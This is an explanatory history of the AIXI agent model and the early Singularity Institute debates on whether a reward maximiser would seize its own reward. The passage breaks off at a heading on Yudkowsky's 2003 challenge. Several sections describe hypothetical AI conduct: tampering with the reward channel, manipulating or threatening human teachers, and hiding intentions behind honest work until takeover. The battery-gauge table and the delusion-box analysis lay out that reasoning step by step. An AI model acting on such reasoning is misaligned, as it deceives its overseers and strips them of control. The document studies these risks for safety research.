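# AIXI, the early Singularity Institute and the founding of DeepMind

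## What AIXI is, and who was discussing it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could generate. Marcus Hutter developed it around 2000, when he was a researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA. He combined Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction with the standard theory of how to choose a sequence of actions under uncertainty. Nobody can build AIXI, because it assumes unlimited computing power. But it is a short, exact definition of what Hutter and some of his readers regarded as a superintelligent machine, so people could now use a formula when arguing about how such a machine would behave.

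Few people discussed AIXI at first, and in the 2000s most of them belonged either to IDSIA or to the mailing lists and blogs around the Singularity Institute, an American charity focused on the effects of advanced AI on humanity. Shane Legg, a doctoral student of Hutter's who later co-founded DeepMind, belonged to both groups. Hutter calls his wider theory Universal Artificial Intelligence, or Universal AI, and AIXI is its central agent.

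### The loop of actions, observations and rewards

In universal AI, an agent and an environment exchange signals in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards can be rare. In chess, the environment might return +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can. The part of its input that carries the reward is called its reward channel.

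*Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), illustrates the loop with a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, another guess may pay better, and a player who does not know the bias has to learn it from the history of the game.

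"As much reward as it can" doesn't specify the period over which reward is counted. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that spends 90 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.1, and then earns 1 in every cycle. The steady agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000. Universal AI therefore needs either a fixed lifetime or a rule that discounts distant rewards. The simplest version of AIXI has a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles.

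AIXI's separation from its environment matters a good deal for the later disputes. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, which share two tapes. One tape carries actions, and the other carries observations and rewards. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot reach, so the agent's actions cannot damage or rewrite its own reasoning, and the environment can affect that reasoning only through the input tape. Unlike a real robot, AIXI is by definition not an embedded agent (one that is a physical part of the world it reasons about). Hutter explains that the reward comes from outside because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate what counts as good.

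An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could search through every possible future and take the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter concedes that this is unremarkable. The hard case is an agent that starts without that knowledge, and for that he drew on Solomonoff's work.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff asked how to predict the next symbol of a sequence, say a string of zeros and ones, when the process behind it is unknown. His answer was to consider every program that could have produced the data so far and to give shorter programs more weight. Suppose *U* is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of a program *p* in bits. The prior probability that a sequence begins with the string *x* is then

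$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs whose output begins with *x*. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, because a program written by coin flips becomes half as likely with every flip. To predict the next bit, one compares the prior probability of *x* followed by 0 with that of *x* followed by 1.

In Legg's example, a program that prints an endless row of 1s takes one short line of code, whereas a program that prints the digits of π is at least ten times as long. Before seeing any data, Solomonoff's predictor therefore assigns the row of 1s a far higher probability. It still keeps π as a possibility, and if the digits of π start to arrive, the first mismatch rules out the programs for the row of 1s. The scheme combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest. Ordinary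 intelligence tests rely on the same preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits a fourth-degree polynomial whose next value is 58, yet the examiner expects 10.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor learns very fast. The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. If μ is the true process behind the sequence, and a computer could calculate its probabilities, then the expected squared errors of the predictor, added up over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most

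$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

For a process that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 35. Because the total error is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero. No result in practical statistics is comparably general, and this one explains much of the enthusiasm for what Hutter built on it.

Solomonoff's predictor, however, does not choose actions. It can forecast the movements of the planets, which do not depend on the forecast, but it cannot play chess, where the agent's moves change what happens next.

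### The AIXI equation

Hutter extended the prediction scheme to agents that act. He let the programs take the agent's actions as input, so that each program became a candidate for the whole environment, and he put the weighted mixture of programs where decision theory would normally require the true environment. In his notation the mixture is the Greek letter ξ ("xi"), and the name AIXI comes from it. In cycle *k* the agent takes the action

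$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term with ℓ(*q*) is the weight of a program *q*, as in Solomonoff's prior. The sum in front of it adds up the weights of all programs that would return exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* if the agent performed the actions *a*. The early part of that history has already happened, so any program that contradicts it contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by ruling out programs in this way as it gains experience.

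The next term is the total reward from the present cycle *k* to the end of the agent's life in cycle *m*. The remaining sums average this total over all the observations and rewards that might still come. Each "max" stands for a later choice, which AIXI assumes it will make as well as possible. The "arg max" at the front selects the first action of the best plan. This alternation between maximizing and averaging resembles how a chess program looks ahead, except that AIXI averages over possible environments where the chess program assumes a hostile opponent.

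A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that only two programs fit the past and that a single cycle remains.

| | Shorter program | Longer program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Weight scaled to sum to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward for action A | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for action B | 0 | 3 |

Action A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Action B has 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI picks A. It would switch to B if B's reward under the longer program were more than 4, so an unlikely hypothesis can still change AIXI's choice if it predicts a large enough reward.

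Now suppose two cycles remain, with the same rewards in each. An agent that had to choose both actions in advance would do best to choose A twice, for an expected total of 1.6. AIXI does better because its second choice can depend on the first result. It starts with A. If A gives 1, AIXI rules out the longer program and chooses A again. If A gives 0, it rules out the shorter program and switches to B, which gives 3. The expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, compared with 2.0 if it started with B. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploration, because the expected total already includes the value of what it learns.

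AIXI itself does this for all programs at once and over its entire lifetime. The weights depend on which universal machine runs the programs, though Hutter considered this effect small.

### What Hutter proved

Hutter established two main results about AIXI's performance, and both are weaker than their usual summaries suggest.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But many agents may be Pareto optimal, and, as Legg notes, the theorem is compatible with all general agents performing badly in most environments. Hutter also proved a "balanced" version, in which any gain in some environments from switching to another agent comes with an equal or greater loss in others.

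The other result concerns learning, and its benchmark is an informed agent, one whose designer knew the true environment in advance. An agent is "self-optimising" if its average future reward approaches that of the informed agent over time. No agent is self-optimising in every environment. Hutter's example is a world with two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward ("heaven") and the other to permanent lack of reward ("hell"). The agent must choose in the first cycle and cannot go back, so later learning does not help. For any agent that does not know which door is which, there is a version of this world in which it chooses wrongly.

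Hutter therefore proved a conditional theorem. If some agent is self-optimising throughout a class of environments, then so is the version of AIXI whose mixture contains only that class. The condition holds for many standard problems, including sequence prediction, repeated games and "ergodic" decision processes, in which no mistake is permanent. Legg and Hutter put the result more simply, writing that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. Strictly, the theorem covers variants of AIXI fitted to each class, and Hutter's own later wording, "a variant is self-optimizing", is more careful. The theorem does not help with the class of all computable environments, because the two doors rule out any agent that is self-optimising throughout it.

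The theorems also give no useful general bound on speed. Legg imagines a room with *N* buttons, one of which gives a reward whenever the agent presses it. With about a million buttons, 20 bits are enough to specify the right one, but an uninformed agent can only try them one by one and will press about half a million on average. The number of mistakes here grows exponentially with the complexity of the true process, whereas in Solomonoff's setting the total error grows in proportion to it. No cleverer agent could avoid this, but it means that an agent that is "optimal in the limit" may fail for longer than anyone would wait. In 2008 Legg called the lack of speed results "a significant weakness in the theory of universal agents".

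In 2003 Hutter called AIXI's universal optimality a claim, and described the rest of his exposition as an attempt to make that claim precise and support it. Nine years later he still wrote of "partial proofs". He also argued that if one accepts the prior weights as reasonable beliefs for an agent that knows nothing, then maximising expected reward under those beliefs is optimal by construction. This was perhaps his strongest argument, and it is sound, but its force depends entirely on the prior.

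### Why nobody can run AIXI, and what AIXItl offers

AIXI cannot be computed, because no procedure can determine in general which programs fit the past. A short program may run for an enormous time before it prints anything, and because of the halting problem, no general test can distinguish a slow program from one that will never print. An algorithm can make successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, but there is no way to know when they have settled. Legg and Hutter add that even with a table of all the program lengths, calculating the expectations over all possible futures would be infeasible.

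Hutter's reply was AIXItl, a computable version restricted to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. The basic idea is to run every such program and use the best action they output. The best action is hard to identify because the true expected reward is uncomputable. Hutter therefore requires each program to output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. A program could be selected because its estimate is too high, so he admits only programs for which there is a formal proof that they never overestimate their reward.

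Before the first cycle, AIXItl checks every string up to a chosen length to see whether it is a valid proof of this kind. It keeps the programs these proofs cover, except those longer than *l* bits. In each cycle, it runs each of the remaining programs for *t* steps, gives a rating of zero to any that have not finished, and takes the action of the program with the highest rating.

AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well, judged by these provable estimates, as any single program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof that it never overrates itself. The abstract of Hutter's exposition omits the proof condition and describes AIXItl as more intelligent than any other agent with the same bounds on time and length. In the body of the text, Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl could pass over a program that acts superbly but can't justify its actions by a high estimate. It could also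 pass over a program that never overrates itself if no proof of this exists, or only a very long one.

AIXItl needs an enormous amount of computation, on the order of 2^*l* × *t* steps per cycle. For programs of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve typed characters, that means running some 10³⁰ programs per action. The search for proofs beforehand takes far more, since a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. AIXItl shows that the ideal does not in principle depend on infinite computation, but it is not a plan for a machine. Legg wrote in 2008 that no attempt to scale the theory down had yet produced an algorithm that mainstream researchers adopted, and that the theory's main use so far was as a tool for studying superintelligence mathematically.

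### The universal intelligence measure

If AIXI is the ideal, one can ask how close other agents come to it. Legg and Hutter began from an informal definition, distilled from many that psychologists and AI researchers had offered: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a score for any agent π,

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

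Here *E* is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Simple environments count for more, and one that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight. Legg and Hutter apply the formula informally to a few cases. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it does well in one complicated environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. They are unsure about humans, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

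AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because Legg derived the measure from an earlier ranking by Hutter that compares agents by the same quantity AIXI maximises. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the connection is "not coincidental". Anyone who accepts the measure as a definition of intelligence must accept AIXI as the most intelligent agent, but someone who doubts the definition has reason to doubt that conclusion too. The measure is also uncomputable because it contains K, so a practical test could only estimate the score from a sample of environments.

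### The group at IDSIA

IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is near Lugano in Switzerland. Hutter issued his 2003 exposition there as a technical report, and Legg did nearly all the research for his thesis there over four years, with grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a senior figure at the institute, sat on Legg's dissertation committee. In his acknowledgements, Legg thanks Tom Schaul and Daan Wierstra, who belonged to the reading group that went through his drafts, and names Alex Graves and Laurent Orseau among the colleagues, at IDSIA and elsewhere, who influenced his work. Universal AI was still a small field. Hutter had moved to Canberra by the end of 2007, and in his thesis of June 2008 Legg still described AIXI as little known in academic circles. He wrote that it had captured the imagination of a different community, which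 was interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities instead of skill at one task.

### The Singularity Institute and its forums

Much of that community met online. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He also started SL4, a mailing list for people who took the prospect of superintelligence seriously. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel ran another list, on AGI. Legg and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to these lists. From 2006 Yudkowsky published mainly on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 the community site LessWrong grew out of it.

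Contributors to the AGI list disagreed widely about the practical value of Hutter's work. Hutter kept some of the posts on his website, unsigned and undated, as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One contributor explains AIXItl as a search through all programs up to a given length and judges the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically", because of the computation needed to try every program before finding the best. That summary leaves out the requirement of a proof and so overstates the guarantee, as retellings tended to do. Another contributor thinks the computation required is a far less serious problem than it looks and estimates that human-level AGI on silicon would be within reach. The excerpt contains no calculation to support this estimate, which is hard to reconcile with Hutter's own figures.

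The Singularity Institute asked whether a machine like AIXI would be good for people, which Hutter's theorems do not address. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length document that the institute published and Goertzel praised, sets out the institute's position. "Friendly AI" means the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The term refers to outward behaviour and does not presuppose any particular mechanism, such as a copy of human friendly instincts. It covers systems at or beyond that level because Yudkowsky expected that an AI might improve itself far past human ability in a short time. For the same reason, he ruled out designs that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

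Yudkowsky wanted a system that could work out the right action from its circumstances and from what its makers had meant, even where they had put it badly, rather than one that relied on a list of friendly actions. In the most ambitious version, his ideal, the AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong. He considers the objection that an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might turn the solar system into computing hardware and wipe out humanity in the process. He replies that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood this human judgement might need no compromise in its design.

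AIXI might well learn what its teachers intend, but by definition it acts on that knowledge only to the extent that doing so brings it reward.

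## Would AIXI seize control of its own reward?

On 24 April 2002 Hutter announced his theory on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, and invited its members to discuss it. The programmer Wei Dai replied the next day in the post *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002). He raised an objection that people were still arguing about ten years later, partly because they could not agree on what Hutter himself thought of it.

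Because AIXI maximises only reward, its makers have to build their own goals into the part of the environment that scores its behaviour. Dai asked how that scoring procedure could be intelligent enough. If the agent is more intelligent than the procedure, it will find weaknesses and collect rewards without accomplishing anything its makers cared about. He gave drug abusers as an example. Dai thought that assuming a scoring procedure as intelligent as the agent would only shift the problem without solving it.

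This behaviour is usually called wireheading. The agent gets reward by taking control of the reward channel instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. For example, a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how clean the floor looks to a camera can earn reward by cleaning the floor or by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. A reward maximiser will use the photograph if that brings more reward over time.

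Dai proposed putting the evaluation inside the agent and giving it objectives about the state of the environment itself. The robot's objective would then be a clean floor, which a photograph would not achieve. People evidently have objectives of this kind, since they care about what happens after they die, which they will never observe. Dai wanted a universal decision algorithm for any set of such objectives, but he expected finding one to be very difficult. In Hutter's theory the environment can be any program, and there was so little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs that nobody knew how to identify, in general, which part of a program represented the floor. Dai later wrote on LessWrong that Hutter had not responded to his post.

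### Hutter's reply from survival

In his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter warns that a clever enough agent might manipulate or threaten the people who teach it to get more reward. He considers this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, because anything more intelligent than humans can manipulate them. His 2003 exposition contains the same warning.

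In the book, Hutter then considers an agent with no humans to manipulate, for example one whose reward serves to keep it alive. Such an agent might hack directly into its reward feedback. Hutter expects AIXI to resist, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compares it to the many people who avoid hard drugs because of the consequences.

This reassurance covers only direct tampering by an agent without human teachers. Hutter had just conceded that an agent with human teachers may manipulate or threaten them, and an agent that frightens its teacher into pressing the reward button controls its reward just as much as one that rewires the button. Hutter largely agreed with Dai's central point that a clever agent will exploit whatever scores it.

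Even for direct tampering, the reply depends on what the agent can do. AIXI's formula has no separate term for survival, and death matters only because no reward follows it. Suppose a robot's reward is the reading on its battery gauge. The robot averages 0.6 per cycle if it works without tampering, and would get the maximum of 1 per cycle if the gauge were stuck at "full". It has 1,000 cycles left.

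| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Leave the gauge alone | 600 |
| Fix the gauge, stop charging, run flat after 200 cycles | 200 |
| Fix the gauge and keep charging | 1,000 |
| Work honestly for 300 cycles while securing a power supply, then fix the gauge | 880 |

Hutter's argument rules out the second plan but not the third or fourth, in which the agent secures both the channel and its own survival. AIXI would still hold back if the attempt were likely to fail. If failure meant no reward ever again, AIXI would gain from an immediate attempt only when its chance of success exceeded 0.6, which is also the average reward for honest work. A higher reward for honest work would raise that threshold, but unless that reward were already at the maximum, a high enough chance of success would still justify tampering.

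The comparison with drugs also fails here, because hard drugs damage the user's health and judgement, while a false reward signal need not damage the machine that receives it. Hutter's reply therefore works for a weak agent that depends on people who would notice the tampering and switch it off. For a stronger agent, the wish to survive is a reason to tamper carefully and make sure nobody can interfere afterwards.

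### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the question in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They divided the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a "delusion box" between that world and the agent's senses. One part of each action affects the inner environment as usual. The other part is a program for the box, which can replace any observation before the agent receives it. The box initially passes all observations through unchanged.

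They then asked which agents would use the box. All four of their candidates are modelled on AIXI and have unlimited computing power, but each values something different.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (AIXI is one) | The reward in its input | Sets the reward permanently to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Feeds itself those observations |
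| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

The argument about the reward maximiser is short. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box pays 1 if the box exists, so this plan is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone pays *r̄* if the box exists and can't pay more than 1 if it does not, so that plan is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

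$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 without tampering will start tampering by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. For an agent that gets 0.9, the figure is about 91%. As in the battery example, a higher reward for honest behavior delays tampering but doesn't rule it out.

These agents are immortal and risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then placed the agent's code inside the environment, which could read and rewrite it. They compared the reward maximiser with a "survival agent", which values only the preservation of its original code. In the case they analysed, the environment could turn the agent into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. The reward maximiser can give itself a reward of 1 in every cycle while its code is intact, but gets 0 after the change. The survival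 agent would assign the same values, so the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically.

Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike the drug user in Hutter's comparison, their reward maximiser can still reason and receive information from the world, because the box can falsify the reward and leave the other observations alone. Hutter had expected the need to survive to keep AIXI from tampering, but in this model the agent tampers and then devotes itself to surviving, since only an interruption can now reduce its reward.

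The results are less general than AIXI's own theorems. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments", and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists. The match with the survival agent is exact only for agents that know their environment in advance and have only those two possible programs. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect learning agents to eventually behave the same way. They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, since it doesn't deceive itself. That is a reason to expect it to pursue knowledge of the real world, but they did not examine what it might do to people in the process.

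### Agents that learn what to value

Dai had wanted to change what the agent cares about, and Daniel Dewey proposed one way to do so at the same 2011 conference. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) starts from AIXI and replaces the reward with a range of possible utility functions. Each one assigns a value to every possible history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent doesn't know which function is right and revises their probabilities as it gains experience.

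The post *Value learners & wireheading* describes how such an agent chooses. It looks through every possible future history and weights each one by how likely an action would make it. It judges each history by the probabilities over utility functions that would hold if that history came to pass. In symbols, with *h* for a complete history and *U* for a utility function, it takes the action

$$a := \arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid \text{past},a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

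The post's example is a drone that brings you a sandwich and can fly either to your workplace or to your home. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to your wanting the sandwich at work, and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to your workplace has an expected value of 0.7. If the drone can check where you are first, it will almost certainly deliver to the right place, so checking first has an expected value of nearly 1. The formula therefore favors finding out what you want, and the drone treats a signal that you are satisfied only as evidence.

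Whether this solves the problem was disputed at once. Tyler (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, recommended Dewey's paper to a newsgroup, and Curt Welch replied the same day. Welch agreed with Dewey's appendix that reward maximisers will succumb to wireheading if they become too intelligent, but he thought the same was true of value learners. He argued that some piece of hardware has to calculate the expected value, while the rest of the machine picks actions that maximise the result. An agent of unbounded intelligence would eventually realise that it could modify the calculator. Tyler thought that systems like Dewey's would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care. But he saw some advantage in building the goal into the agent, because an agent with an external critic has to reconstruct the goal from a reward signal.

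Welch's objection fails against Dewey's formula. The drone scores each possible future by the utility of the history in it, so a future in which it has rewired its calculator and delivered no sandwich scores 0, whatever number the calculator would then display. The objection is a good one against a machine trained only to raise the number on the calculator, and an engineer who set out to build Dewey's drone might end up with that machine instead.

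The formula also has a weakness that Welch didn't mention. The agent judges each future by the utility functions that would seem right in that future, so it can gain by steering what it learns. If the drone treats any entry in your calendar as evidence of where you want lunch, it may write an entry that suits its route. A sound learning rule would ignore entries the drone wrote itself, which is possible because the history includes the drone's actions, but someone has to design that rule correctly. Moreover, Dewey's utility functions apply to histories of actions and observations, whereas Dai had asked for objectives about the environment's internal state. The goal-seeking agent had an incentive to use the delusion box because its goal concerned observations.

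In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute also set aside reward maximisers and considered AIs that value states of affairs instead. They give two reasons in a footnote. A reward maximiser may wirehead, and it may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. The second reason makes it hard to apply the survival result to AIXI as Hutter defined it. Ring and Orseau's agent can observe its own code and plan to protect it. AIXI, which is not an embedded agent, could still learn that a cut wire means no more reward, but it can't represent the destruction of the computer it runs on.

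### The dispute over what Hutter believed

Hutter returned to the subject in two articles of February 2012. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of competing artificial agents that come closer to AIXI as their computing power grows, and lists questions about them that the theory might settle. He answers "likely no" to whether AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, because it would die and the total reward would be small. He answers "likely yes" to whether it would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He leaves open whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths, killers or friendly, and says that most of the questions on his list are still open.

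In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter discusses a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines its battery level and bodily condition with payments from teachers. He repeats his answer about drugs, followed by "but see" and a reference to Ring and Orseau. He evidently knew that their result suggested the opposite, though he did not say whether it had changed his mind.

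Later in 2012 Yudkowsky attributed a much stronger view to Hutter. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had suggested building AI as a tool and not as an agent. In his reply, Yudkowsky complained that designers rarely see how their own designs would go wrong, but he called Hutter an exception. He wrote that Hutter had defined AIXI so exactly that, after some discussion with people from the Singularity Institute, Hutter realised it "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the reply, made a similar claim in a separate comment, writing that Yudkowsky's informal argument about AIXI and the delusion box had "convinced the AIXI originators".

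A LessWrong reader who knew Hutter slightly thought this was out of character and wrote to all three. Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions," and referred the reader to *Can Intelligence Explode?* for his views. Shulman explained that he had overheard part of a conversation at a Singularity Summit a few years earlier, in which Yudkowsky met resistance and later agreement. The other person was Schmidhuber, not Hutter.

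Yudkowsky told the reader to publish the exchange. He said that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself of things" and then need convincing again, and that people often believe they have always held their present opinions. He accepted that he might have misremembered, but he recalled "pretty strongly" that Hutter had responded to the problem by inventing an equation for a variant of AIXI with extremely steep discounting. This agent would stay in its box and press its own button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Yudkowsky proposed that he and Hutter start over without blame and record a public conversation.

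The published record supports Hutter's version. He wrote in 2005 and again in 2012 that AIXI would probably not tamper directly with its reward, and he did not conclude in either text that it would kill its users. According to another LessWrong commenter, he said at a 2010 conference that he could prove AIXI would not wirehead in some cases but not in all, which is consistent with both texts. Yudkowsky's version rests on his memory of a private discussion, and Shulman could not corroborate it because his own memory concerned Schmidhuber. Hutter may still have said something in conversation that he later forgot or no longer believed.

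Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in an edit to LessWrong's wiki, credits Yudkowsky with making an argument similar to Ring and Orseau's before they did, and cites an SL4 post whose place in the archive dates it to January 2005. Dai's post is almost three years older, so it has the earlier claim to the argument.

### Hutter's later papers

Hutter's published position had changed by 2016. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (2016), which he co-wrote, starts from the premise that generally intelligent reward maximisers have an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor". It proposes instead an agent that treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, much as Dewey's agent treats its experience. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to wirehead. It refers only to the agent's own beliefs, so designers do not have to list forbidden actions.

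Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter go further in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). They write that AIXI "would eventually seek arbitrary power in the world" so that it could intervene in how its reward is provided, and they consider this a straightforward consequence of telling it to maximise reward. They add that a reward-maximising agent could make its control last by taking over the world and neutralising every intelligent threat to it, meaning, in practice, people. Hutter thus put his name to a conclusion close to the view he had disowned eight years earlier, though this is not evidence of what he said to Yudkowsky.

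The three researchers also designed an agent without this motive, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts in episodes of fixed length and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator is outside, it has received all of the episode's rewards. Power over the outside world would therefore not increase its reward. The equation that Yudkowsky remembered relied on a similar idea, since an agent that hardly looks ahead has little reason to secure its future.

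BoMAI plans with the world model it considers most probable. A human mentor sometimes acts in its place, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects reward at least about as well as the mentor. Proving that it stays harmless is harder, because the model it uses might wrongly imply that events outside the room affect its reward. To exclude this, they assume that any accurate model containing such a mistake needs more memory than the true one, roughly because it has to simulate more of the world. BoMAI's prior penalises memory use, and a severe enough penalty brings the probability that it eventually uses only harmless models as close to 1 as one likes.

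The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, for which there is little evidence. Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents that scored above the median on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments, those for larger environments used more memory. They present this as a sign that the assumption can be tested. They offer only informal reasons for confidence that BoMAI is safe before it settles on harmless models. BoMAI could also give the operator a convincing but wrong answer, or threaten to cause damage outside the room. They doubt that such a threat would be credible, because the operator could choose to do nothing after leaving the room. Like AIXI, BoMAI would need far more computing power than any real computer could provide.

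A third paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), examines why an agent would come to care about the channel. In its example, people send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them and leave the agent to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent has seen came through the channel.

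AIXI faces the same ambiguity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which still uses AIXI as the upper bound of intelligence, describes it as highly uncertain at first about both the environment and the reward function. Two programs might fit AIXI's past equally well. In one, finishing a task produces reward. In the other, a voltage on a wire produces reward, and so far only finished tasks have caused the voltage. If the first program is 10 bits shorter, AIXI treats it as about a thousand times as likely.

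AIXI can find out which program is right by putting a voltage on the wire for one cycle. If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle, AIXI loses about 0.5 by running the test. If the second program is right, controlling the wire will earn an extra 0.5 in every later cycle, or 5,000 over 10,000 cycles. Even if the chance of that is one in a thousand, the expected gain is about 5, ten times the lost reward, so AIXI runs the test. If its reward input really is the wire, the test confirms the second program.

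This example assumes that the agent gives up little by running the test and that nobody reacts to it. Cohen and colleagues also rely on a few other assumptions. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, two of them concern the agent's power. The agent must have a rich set of possible actions, which internet access might provide, and an advanced agent must be likely to beat a weaker one in any winnable game. The second assumption defeats Hutter's old reply because it implies that the agent could take the channel and keep it. Someone who thinks people could reliably stop the agent from doing this can accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

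Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and explain their main worries about them. The remedies include making the agent myopic, as in BoMAI, having it imitate people, making it averse to risk, and letting it infer human goals from human behaviour.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to how an agent would behave before it has any control over its reward. It presents tampering as rational for an agent that seriously pursues maximum reward. An agent that foresees that it might later overwrite its reward has a reason to preserve itself and hide its intentions now. It might do its assigned tasks only to avoid suspicion until it could take over. The paper calls this scenario speculative. It corresponds to the fourth plan in the battery example, with the honest cycles as cover, so good behaviour during those cycles would not reveal which plan the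 agent was following.

The argument concerns agents that actually maximise reward, but most of the misbehaviour researchers see in current systems has a simpler cause. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes ordinary reward hacking from wireheading. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward measures what its designers specified, but that is a poor proxy for what they wanted. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement itself. Better-specified rewards can help with reward hacking, but wireheading calls for systems that cannot gain control of their own reward signals. Dai's 2002 objection covers both, since an agent can exploit a weak evaluator without tampering with it.

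## Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge: AIXI as a test of safety ideas

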